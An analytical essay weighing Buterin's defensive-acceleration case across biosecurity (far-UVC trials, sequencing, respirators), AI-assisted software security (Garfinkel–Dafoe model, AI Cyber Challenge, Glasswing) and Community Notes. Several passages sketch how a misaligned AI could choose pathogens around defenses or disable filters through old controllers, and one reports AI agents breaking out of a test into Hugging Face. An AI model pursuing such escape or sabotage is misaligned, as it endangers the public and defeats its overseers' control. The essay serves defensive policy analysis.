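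Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial's result as a worst-case estimate. A real attempt would be harder because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. But the models are now more than a year old, and many participants used them clumsily. The trial also studied novices, while Esvelt's example was a virologist. Someone who already has the manual skills and can recognize a wrong answer might gain more from the same model, or might need it less.

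AI companies have to decide whether each new model gives too much help of this kind, but Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice is enough to matter. A company that places its model above or below a danger threshold is therefore also deciding what the threshold means. The trial suggests that a company relying on written biology tests may overestimate the help a novice would get in practice. That error is on the safe side, but a company could also underestimate the help by treating one small null result as reassurance about a much stronger model.

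### Cleaning the air

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filtration traps particles as air passes through. Engineers measure both in air changes per hour. Airliners get more than 20 when their systems are running, and Esvelt noted that they were considerably safer than other indoor spaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reaching that rate in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy.

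Ultraviolet light is a cheaper way to kill microbes in the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or point them at the upper part of the room. Far-UVC lamps use shorter wavelengths, usually 222 nanometers, which proteins absorb strongly. The light stops in the outer layer of skin and the tear film over the eye, but it still gets through microbes because they are far smaller, so far-UVC lamps can shine directly into a room full of people.

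Laboratory studies leave little doubt that both kinds of lamp kill airborne microbes, but how many infections they prevent is much less clear. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested conventional lamps in four Australian care homes over 110 weeks. They divided each home into two matched zones and alternated which zone had its lamps on. Residents caught 248 respiratory infections with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The estimated reduction was 9 percent, with a confidence interval from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. The researchers later analyzed the trend over the whole period and found a statistically significant 12 percent reduction in weekly infections, but they had not planned that analysis at the start.

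Buterin's factor of 4 means preventing 75 percent of transmission. The Australian result is far below that and does not support a factor of 4. It does not rule one out for a fully equipped society, however, because the trial's lamps were only in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. Residents could still catch a virus in their bedrooms, and staff and visitors could bring in infections from unprotected places outside.

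One result for far-UVC looks much better, but another from the same study is inconclusive. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Danish care homes without lamps with two that had them. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in its common rooms. They were only 31 percent lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, and that estimate was so uncertain that the lamps could have doubled these infections.

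The home with more light had a smaller reduction, which would be surprising if the light was responsible. Each lamp group had only one home, so other differences between the homes could explain the result. The home with the 88 percent reduction had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and their affiliations include the company that makes the lamps. They call the results preliminary and want a randomized trial, which seems right.

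Several trials are on the way. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues) describes a randomized trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Far UVC light devices in long term care facilities to reduce infections*, lists three homes and identical-looking placebo lamps that emit no far-UVC. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet in French nursing homes. The results should give a much better idea of what number should replace Buterin's 4.

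Even if a trial succeeds, far-UVC lamps would work too slowly to fully protect people at close range. Esvelt estimated that a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter kills about 90 percent of microbes. At the average intensity in the smaller Danish common rooms, about 1.3 microwatts per square centimeter, a lamp needs 13 to 26 minutes to deliver that dose. Some laboratory results imply that the air clears several times faster, but people in conversation inhale each other's breath within seconds. Esvelt therefore thought that today's lamps, even if installed everywhere, would probably fail on their own against a new disease as contagious as measles. He hoped for bright ultraviolet LEDs that switch on when people talk or cough. In 2022 their efficiency still had to improve at least fiftyfold to compete on price, and nobody had shown that the dose was safe for people.

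### Finding an outbreak early

An ordinary PCR test looks for a known genetic sequence, so it can't find a new virus. An attacker who learns which sequence it targets can also try to avoid it. Esvelt proposed instead to sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, or perhaps from an aircraft's air filter, and use software to find fragments that become exponentially more common at one site or turn up at several. The pathogen doesn't have to be known in advance, because anything that causes a pandemic has to spread in this way.

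Early detection matters most for a disease that spreads silently, as HIV did for years before doctors noticed it and as the weapons in *AI 2027* do until a chemical triggers them. Buterin argues that widespread sequencing would make such an attack very hard to carry out, even if the attacker released several agents that were dangerous only in combination. He is probably right about the viruses, though sequencing would not detect the chemical.

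Early warning is cheap by the standards of national defense. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that the United States could monitor sewage at all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at major airports might cost tens of millions. He expected both figures to fall as sequencing became cheaper. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to build such a system, is now SecureBio Detection, part of a nonprofit that works on pandemic defense.

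Sequencing gives people time to respond but does not itself prevent infections, so its value depends on what they have ready to use.

### Vaccines and protective equipment

Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a new virus's genome, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take much longer. American and G7 plans call for a vaccine within 100 days. Esvelt noted that 100 days after scientists first sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected about a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. A virus released in several airports at once would spread even faster.

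Buterin hopes to shorten the whole process to a month, with nasal spray vaccines that local facilities can make and people can give themselves. The speed matters because, if infections double every three days, 1,000 cases become about a million in a month, but in 100 days there would be no one left to infect.

Making a vaccine quickly doesn't help if it cannot stop the virus. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and Esvelt thought that states, and even unusually competent terrorists, could engineer a virus to resist treatments they knew about. Supporters of d/acc who, like Buterin, want defenses to be open source therefore face an awkward choice. Publishing a vaccine design helps poor countries protect themselves, but a skilled attacker could also use it to work out how to evade the vaccine. Publishing the design of an air filter carries much less risk, because filters work by trapping particles,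 and it is hard to engineer a virus to avoid that.

For these reasons Esvelt had more confidence in protective equipment. He wanted a comfortable respirator that untrained people could wear all day, with a battery-powered pump to supply clean air. It would have to meet a very high standard. He estimated that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units. An excellent filter would cut this to between one and six, which might still be enough to infect the wearer. He therefore suggested adding germicidal light inside the device.

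Esvelt proposed protective equipment for essential workers rather than for everybody. The people who supply food, water, power, policing, health care and critical manufacturing make up roughly 10 percent of the American population. If they can keep working safely, society can survive a terrible epidemic even while R is above 1. This goal is more modest than Buterin's and probably more achievable. Esvelt thought that equipment for one person in seven should cost less than $300 a person, including distribution. If he meant $300 for each worker, the United States would need about $14 billion.

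But no cheap version of this respirator existed in 2022. Ordinary equipment is also in short supply. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, a 2024 study by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity and a partner found that industry cannot make enough high-quality respirators for future pandemics. A stockpile avoids this problem only if someone pays for it years in advance.

### Testing the factor of 18

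Suppose that Buterin's numbers are right wherever people use the defenses. Some transmission will still happen in homes, buses and workplaces that don't have them. If the defenses cover a share c of transmission and cut that share 18 times, then

R = R0 × (1 − c + c/18).

The term 1 − c is the share of transmission that continues as before. For a disease like measles, with an R0 of 15, covering 60 percent of transmission gives 15 × (0.4 + 0.033), or 6.5, so the epidemic still grows rapidly.

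| Share of transmission covered | R if R0 is 3 | R if R0 is 6 | R if R0 is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Coverage at which R reaches 1 | 71% | 88% | 99% |

An R0 of 3 is close to common estimates for the original strain of COVID-19. Stopping such a disease takes about 71 percent coverage, which a determined country might achieve. Stopping measles takes about 99 percent, and no country is likely to reach that with equipment that people have to buy, install and maintain. Better defenses would hardly help, because measles would still require 93 percent coverage even if they blocked every infection wherever people used them.

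The outbreak in Buterin's 2042 story can die out with only 60 percent of people cooperating because the air filters protect almost everyone else too. Such defenses are valuable because they work without anyone's cooperation. If clean air cuts all transmission by a factor of 4 and the people who cooperate cut theirs by a further factor of 3, the combination can stop any disease with an R0 below about 6.7. That would include the original strain of COVID-19 but not measles.

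The multiplication assumes that the defenses act independently, so that each one removes the same fraction of whatever transmission the others leave. But they may overlap. Filters and quarantine could both prevent infections in offices while doing little for a family that shares a small apartment. If none of the defenses affect a quarter of transmission, R can't fall below a quarter of R0.

The individual factors are also uncertain. If better air prevented only 9 percent of transmission, as a crude reading of the Australian trial suggests, the combined factor would fall from 18 to about 5. Quarantine can reduce transmission by a factor of 3 only if a test works before people become contagious and people can afford to stay home. Esvelt noted that people with influenza often infect others about two and a half days after catching it, which leaves very little time. But a combined factor of 5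 would still bring an R0 of 3 down to 0.6 with full coverage, so the case for these defenses against a moderately contagious disease does not depend on Buterin's exact numbers.

Partial coverage can also help a great deal even if R stays above 1. Suppose that an outbreak starts with 1,000 cases, that each patient infects others after five days, and that a vaccine arrives after 100 days. With an R of 3, the outbreak would infect most of the world before then. Coverage of 60 percent would lower R to 1.3 and keep infections below a million over the same period. For measles, the same coverage would delay the billionth infection only from about day 26 to day 37. Air defenses therefore complement vaccines well against a disease like COVID-19, but much less well against the most contagious diseases.

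### The cost of covering the buildings

Most of the tools needed to stop a disease like COVID-19, including filters, ventilation, germicidal lamps, sequencing machines and rapid tests, are already on sale, so the main constraint is deployment. Stopping a measles-like disease also requires inventions such as Esvelt's respirator and his ultraviolet LEDs.

In the trials, the four Australian homes needed 179 ultraviolet appliances for 380 beds, in the common areas alone. The Danish home with lamps only in its common rooms used 30 for 76 residents, or about one lamp for every two and a half people. At that ratio, a city of a million people would need 400,000 lamps to cover just one of the places where each person spends time. Installing 1,000 a day would take more than a year. Installers could do better by starting with the rooms where the most transmission happens, but the last few percent of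 coverage would still be the hardest to achieve.

Esvelt expected employers to pay for far-UVC lamps, because common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. His own prices make this doubtful. In 2022 the fixtures cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square meters. If each office worker takes up 10 square meters, that is $1,000 to $2,000 per worker, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of all infections to pay for themselves. If they prevented only 9 to 12 percent, as the Australian lamps did, the employer would save around $200 per worker each year. Installing and running the lamps in the offices of a million workers would cost at least as much each year as Esvelt's sewage monitoring for the whole United States.

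*Are far UVC interventions overhyped*, an online discussion, cites an unpublished estimate that one extra air change per hour costs about $136 with ventilation and $14 with germicidal ultraviolet. These figures are secondhand and don't establish that far-UVC is cheap. The same discussion quotes an assessment that current systems cost too much to deploy at scale, though there are reasons to expect a large drop in cost.

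Manufacturers also have trouble proving that their product works. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) argues that no company can afford the evidence that cautious health institutions expect, and that nobody coordinates the academic research. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) adds that hospitals face uncertain regulation and have no standard guidelines for safety or performance. Esvelt reported that an American professional body's daily limit for far-UVC on the skin was about 20 times the international commission's limit, which the Danish homes followed. Resolving this difference would cost far less than installing the lamps and could change how many a building needs.

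Governments and philanthropists could help a lot by paying for trials of air-cleaning technology and then becoming its first large customers. The spending would be worthwhile even if nobody ever released an engineered virus, because clean air also reduces ordinary illness. But this would take years, and whether there is enough time depends partly on how quickly AI advances.

### What the defenses miss

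Respirators, filters and lamps protect against diseases that spread between people through the air. They do little against an agent that spreads mainly through food, water, insects or crops. Buterin admits that his argument doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones.

Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary organisms. Biologists worry mostly about mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. A good air filter would still trap it. But if it could grow in soil and infect animals and plants as well as people, clean indoor air would protect only a small part of what humans depend on.

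Buterin sets mirror life aside because it could not produce the sudden, clean victory in *AI 2027*, and because he finds it easier to see how both sides could defend against it. The first reason is plausible, since bacteria would need time to spread through the environment. But a slow disaster can still be irreversible, and he doesn't explain what the defense would be.

Esvelt's own experience suggests a better test. When he first thought of using gene editing to spread a trait through a wild species, he told nobody until he was confident that the technology favored defense. The edit would take many generations to spread, sequencing would easily detect it, and a second edit could overwrite it. Mirror bacteria might also spread slowly, but there is no obvious way to overwrite them once established. For threats that no foreseeable countermeasure could stop, Esvelt advised scientists to say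 nothing and pursue a safer line of research. D/acc has little to add here, because protection depends entirely on people not building the threat.

### Terrorists, states and an opponent who plans around the defenses

The defenses look good against a terrorist group. Such a group will probably have to use an agent that others have already described, and it can't easily test whether that agent will get past filters and respirators. High coverage could stop a disease about as contagious as COVID-19. If the disease is as contagious as measles, early warning and protected workers could still keep society running. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Esvelt also recommended, would reduce the number of attempts.

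A state has better scientists and could design around known vaccines, but it must also protect its own population and can expect retaliation if others identify it as the source. Defenses against airborne pathogens would make the result of a state attack harder to predict, which should add to deterrence, though they would not make the attack harmless.

A misaligned AI system could have the skills of a state but no population of its own that could catch the disease. It could find out where the filters are and choose an agent or a route that avoids them. It could also release a dozen pathogens at once, as in *AI 2027*, so that vaccine makers would need a dozen vaccines. Clean air would hold up better, since the same filter works against every airborne agent, but coverage would still have to be high enough to stop the most contagious of the twelve.

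Such a system could also attack the equipment. Fans, lamps, sequencing machines and powered respirators all need electricity, so a long blackout would weaken all of them at once. Detectors also need software updates and honest reporting. Equipment can be disabled even without an attack, as the Danish researchers found when someone unplugged a few of their lamps. Buildings with simple filters, local backup power and windows that open would be harder to disable than ones that depend on a central network. Esvelt's stockpiles would also help if they included spare parts and people could get to them without relying on a computer system.

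Biological defenses could still make an AI system's attack slower and less certain, which might give it a reason to hold back. But the calculations that make these defenses look strong measure how much transmission they cover for a fixed disease. An opponent that plans around the defenses chooses the disease after seeing that coverage, and can switch off part of it before releasing the disease. Secure software would prevent the opponent from switching off the defenses, so their reliability depends on the computers that run them.

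## Does AI help those who defend software more than those who attack it?

Hackers usually get into a computer by exploiting a flaw in its software or by deceiving someone who has access. AI tools that search for flaws help both sides, so whether AI favors defense depends on which flaws attackers find that defenders have missed, and on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they do find.

### One hundred flaws

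A zero-day is a flaw that the makers and users of a program don't know about, so they have had no time to fix it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled how many zero-days an attacker can expect to hold as both sides search harder. They found that more investment in the search favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker has found it and the defender has not. The probability of that is x(1 − x), so the attacker has 100·x(1 − x) usable flaws on average.

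| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker holds | Chance that it holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 95% | about 5 | 99% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. When both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. The attacker does best when each side finds half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to two armies growing along a border of fixed length. At first the attacker can mass its troops against the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough to cover the whole line.

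The table is based on the assumption that both sides are equally good at searching. If the attacker finds 95 percent of the flaws and the defender finds 50 percent, the attacker has 95 × 0.5 = 47.5 usable flaws. If these rates are reversed, the attacker has only 2.5.

Even a few flaws that defenders miss can be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one. When each side finds 95 percent of the flaws, the attacker almost certainly still has one to use. Some attacks need several, however. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero-day flaws in Windows. Defenders therefore gain a lot by designing systems in which no single flaw gives an attacker control.

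Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the search, but programmers add them constantly, so defenders reach the favorable phase only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. They also assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If the discoveries overlap more than they would by chance, the defender gains. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 50. If the defender's 50 include 40 of the attacker's, the attacker is left with 10 usable flaws, instead of the 25 expected by chance.

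Attackers and defenders may well find more of the same flaws as both switch from human experts to similar AI tools. *Examine Your Assumptions*, a newsletter article, describes a case from August 2026 involving PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. One security firm used an OpenAI model to find two severe flaws in code that had been in use for more than a decade, and another firm found the same flaws two days later with a Google model. This is a single, secondhand case, but it is what one would expect if AI tools tend to find the same flaws.

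### Why Buterin expects the defense to win

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent flaw-finder would find a lot of flaws in the short term. But he thinks the "endgame" strongly favors defense, because if everyone has good flaw-finding tools, developers can run them on each new version of a program before they release it. Attackers can then search only code that developers have already searched with similar tools.

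Formal verification could make the search for flaws more certain. An ordinary test runs a program on some inputs and checks the results, so it can miss a flaw that appears only with other inputs. In formal verification, programmers write a specification, which states exactly what the program must and must not do. They then construct a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. A proof that no incoming message can make a program write outside its own memory would rule out a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has thought of. Such proofs have usually required too much expert work for ordinary software, but AI could do much of that work.

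Sandboxing limits the damage from remaining flaws by running a program where it cannot reach the rest of the machine. Web browsers do this with websites, and Buterin considers the shift from installed programs to browser-based ones a large gain in security, because a program in a browser can't open arbitrary files.

Enclosures are most useful in layers. If each of three independent layers stops 90 percent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through all of them. Three extra layers could offset a thousandfold increase in the number of attacks, which is encouraging because AI makes it easier to attack repeatedly. But the layers are also software and can have flaws of their own. Anthropic (2026) lists a high-severity flaw that its models found in Firecracker, a program that isolates other programs from the machine they run on. Layers that share a component can also fail together from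 a single cause.

All of these protections run on chips, and a proof about a program usually assumes that the chip does what its designers say. Buterin therefore wants hardware that people can check and factories that build the checks into manufacturing. He mentions IRIS, an early project to make chips easier to verify, as a starting point.

His evidence is weaker than his explanation. He shows a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, but an AI research tool compiled the figures, and they assume top-quality security practices, which most software doesn't have. A better example comes from his 2023 essay. Anyone who can hack the right wallets can anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of the money has stayed where it is for over a decade. Hackers have usually failed to break the best defenses despite that reward, though they did not yet have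 today's AI tools.

Buterin also argues that if the 100 million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027* can't produce code without these flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure software is impossible in principle. But as with his biological defenses, people benefit in time only if some of that AI is working for them.

### What a proof does not cover

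Buterin gives two reasons why some flaws will remain. Human intentions are complicated, so a specification can be wrong even if the code is proven to meet it. And where security isn't critical, companies will probably use cheaper programming to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither reason applies to the most important question, whether an attacker can take full control of a system that keeps people alive.

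He is partly right, because "no stranger may control this drug pump" is much easier to specify than "this pump must always do what is best for the patient". But even a simple specification can leave something out. Engineers might prove that a pump never exceeds the dose on its settings screen and forget to limit the dose that someone can enter, in which case the proof would still be valid if an attacker entered a lethal dose.

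It is also hard to say which software keeps people alive. A hospital may classify its pumps as critical and its scheduling system as ordinary office software, but if the scheduling system fails for a month, patients will miss treatments they need. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the software at a hospital, a power company or a food distributor needs to meet the highest standard, and each system added makes the task larger.

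### A contest with planted flaws

The best controlled evidence that AI can help defenders comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams had to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and records of all seven finalists. The organizers built the final from 24 open-source projects and hid 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that an AI model could not recall the answers from its training. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems ran on their own for about 143 hours.

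The contest awarded three times as many points for a successful patch as for proof that a flaw existed. The organizers also inspected the patches by hand afterward, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Manual inspection matters because a patch can block the one attack that revealed a flaw, and pass the usual tests, without fixing the underlying mistake.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 percent found and 25 percent patched in the semifinal a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11.

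This was fast, cheap and much better than the year before, but it would still leave an attacker with many flaws to exploit. If a program had 100 flaws and the defender patched 68, an attacker who independently found 86 could still use about 28 of them. Even if both sides found the same 86, the attacker could use the 18 that the defender found but did not patch.

The contest also made the defenders' work easier in some ways. Every scored project came with small programs for feeding it test inputs, and the organizers excluded five challenges that lacked them from the scoring. Teams also didn't have to convince a project's maintainers to accept a patch or get it installed on anyone's computer.

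### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and researchers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, so that defenders could search before attackers had an equally good tool. If this works, the attacker has about 2.5 usable flaws instead of 47.5. The head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and models that anyone can download keep improving, though they lag behind the best closed ones.

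By August, Anthropic was giving business customers the results of code scans by a newer model, Mythos 5, but not direct access to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work. OpenAI has a comparable program called Patch the Planet, which produced the first of the two PHP discoveries.

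Glasswing participants found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, which doesn't say how many were fixed. Anthropic publishes more detail about its own search of open-source software. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself.

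| Anthropic's open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog is due to timing, since a flaw reported in late October could hardly have a patch by November 2. Still, maintainers could catch up only if reports fell sharply or patches rose several times over.

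The reports also cover only part of what the models found. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94 percent to be real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check, so most were still waiting to be reviewed or sent. Anthropic had said in May that the bottleneck was people's capacity to sort, report and patch the flaws.

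The harshest critic of the program is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. The true number is probably higher, because he lists 442 published flaws that he credits to Anthropic. But even the dashboard's count of 629 is small compared with the number of reports.

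Garrity also doubts that the findings are as good as they look. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine. The security firms confirmed a far higher share, 94 percent. Volunteers may therefore spend much of their time showing that reported flaws don't exist.

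By his count, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. This is harder to interpret, because some may just be repeated reports. But Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix the same flaws if Anthropic's findings waited too long. If that is happening, it supports the idea that AI tools produce overlapping discoveries. Overlap helps defenders only when they fix what they find, because an attacker with similar tools has probably also found the flaws still waiting to be fixed.

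### How strong the attackers' tools have become

In September 2026, OpenAI rated its own model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the rating means that a model could, roughly, break into well-defended systems without human help. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full capability.

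A model this good at finding flaws in software is also a risk to the defenders who use it, because it may attack something they want to protect. In July, OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Defenders face less of this danger if they receive only the model's findings, but the company that runs the model still has to contain it.

Data on real attacks are less alarming. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers compared disclosed flaws with those attackers used. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but attackers used only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed during the year. They used 141 flaws in total in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds.

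So attackers are using more flaws, but nowhere near all of those that AI finds. This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, AI seems to find more serious flaws. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run commands on the machine remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. The researchers think this is largely because people point AI at sensitive software. Second, the data include only attacks that somebody noticed. An attacker could collect hundreds of flaws for later use, and none would appear in the figures.

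### From a patch to a protected machine

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. The Times Leader editorial cites a study that found companies fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws attackers were known to be using last year. It adds that many organizations still take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw. Attackers can be much faster. In one case from Google's data, an AI research agent found a flaw in a remote-access product, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its public disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week.

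This changes the hundred-flaw example, which assumed that the defender fixes everything it finds. If the defender fixes only a share p of those flaws before an attacker can use them, the attacker has 100·x(1 − px) usable flaws, where x is the share of flaws each side finds. When both sides find 95 percent, the attacker has about 5 usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds, 50 if it fixes half, and 72 if it fixes 26 percent.

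If the defender fixes less than half of what it finds, the attacker's total keeps rising as both sides search harder, until both have found every flaw, so more searching never starts to favor the defender. Buterin's endgame therefore requires good patching as well as good searching. Finding flaws before release would avoid much of the problem, because those flaws wouldn't need to be patched on customers' machines. But this doesn't help with code that people already run.

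Publishing a patch can increase the risk to anyone who is slow to install it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Google's researchers attribute most of the recent growth in attacks to flaws that were already public, and suggest that attackers may be using AI to analyze the patches.

Installing every patch immediately also carries risks. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that outages in mid-November hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, apparently in part because of rushed patches. A hospital that tests a patch for two weeks may be right to worry more about breaking its own systems than about hackers.

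Defenders are not patching flaws as fast as AI finds them. People had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws by November 13, more than twice the total for 2025. The gap could still close, since AI can also help with the slow steps that come after a flaw is found. Microsoft tested an AI tool on the core of the Linux operating system, and the tool verified each suspected flaw in an average of 22 minutes and for $3.60, according to the editorial. AI models are also getting better at writing patches. Additional money is therefore better spent on checking flaws, repairing them and installing the patches than on finding more flaws. Anthropic's $35 million in credits will help if maintainers use them to produce good patches, but not if the main result is more reports.

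### Who is left behind

The gap is smallest for people whose software updates itself. Someone with a current phone and browser benefits from a large company's security team without doing anything. Large organizations can also narrow it somewhat by hiring more people. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler.

A town's water utility can't do that. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to organizations that lag behind in security. The companies that supply their devices and cloud services give them some protection, but many also run software that they wrote or adapted themselves, and no outside company will search it for flaws. Cheap AI tools now make that search worthwhile for attackers, even when the organization is too small to have justified a human hacker's time.

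*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that attackers have a significant advantage against critical infrastructure because it can stay unpatched for years or decades. Some systems cannot stop running long enough for an update. Others depend on a company that has gone out of business or must stay compatible with another old program. The paper says that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be much more resilient.

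This is a serious problem for the rest of d/acc. Ventilation controls, ultraviolet lamps and sequencing machines are likely to stay in use for many years, and a building manager may not know that they contain software. If a misaligned AI system tried to disable a city's biological defenses, it would probably not need to break the best-defended software, because it could start with an old building controller.

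Buterin proposes a liability rule that would cover this equipment. If an AI takes over a machine, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to do catastrophic harm, the machine's owner or operator would be legally liable. At present, an owner who neglects security often bears only part of the harm, because the hijacked machine may hurt other people. Liability would give owners a reason to protect those people too. The rule would apply to laboratories as well as computers, and it would not require a regulator to predict which kind of AI will be dangerous.

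The rule would work best for owners who have money and a practical way to improve their security. It would work less well for a small clinic that could never pay for a catastrophe, or for a utility whose supplier no longer exists. Lawsuits are useless after a disaster that leaves no courts, so the rule would have to change behavior beforehand, perhaps by making owners buy insurance and letting insurers inspect their systems. That might still push everyone to the same few security companies and cloud providers, which would raise the risk of common-cause failure. For owners who can't afford to replace old equipment, a public subsidy would probably achieve more than the threat of a lawsuit.

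Better code does not stop attackers who deceive authorized users. A verified program will still carry out a fooled user's commands, because its specification requires it to. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks based on deception for later work. Buterin wants physical security keys to replace passwords, which would defeat many of the tricks hackers use to steal logins. But a key can't stop an employee from approving a payment, installing a program or opening a laboratory door because a caller sounded convincing and gave a good reason.

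## Can tools for judging information withstand persuasive AI?

A caller can talk an employee into opening a laboratory door even when all the software works correctly. Protecting people's judgment is harder than protecting a computer, partly because people disagree about what counts as an attack.

An investment scheme may look like a fraud to outsiders while its members defend it, and in an argument over vaccines each side may see the other as the attacker. Buterin concludes that information defense has to be more collective than cyber defense, because it takes a large group of people to work out what might be true. If a tool relied on a single authority, that authority could decide which opinions count as attacks.

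Persuasion can also benefit the person it works on. A doctor who talks a frightened patient into a necessary operation uses some of the same skills as a swindler. A firewall can block an intruder, but a tool for judging information that blocked every persuasive argument would leave people worse informed.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes, the system that lets users of X attach corrections to posts, avoids asking anyone to decide who is lying. Users rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in this formula:

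predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater intercept is high for people who rate most notes generously. The viewpoint factors place raters and notes on a common scale, so their product is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program infers this scale from which people tend to rate the same notes alike, without being told who is on the left or the right. The note intercept is the approval left over after the model attributes as much as it can to generosity and shared viewpoint. X generally displays a note when its intercept reaches about 0.4.

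Suppose 900 raters belong to camp A, with a viewpoint of −1, and 100 belong to camp B, with a viewpoint of +1. All are equally generous, and the overall mean is 0.4.

| | Approval in camp A | Approval in camp B | Approval overall | Note viewpoint | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 82% | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bridging note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.4 |

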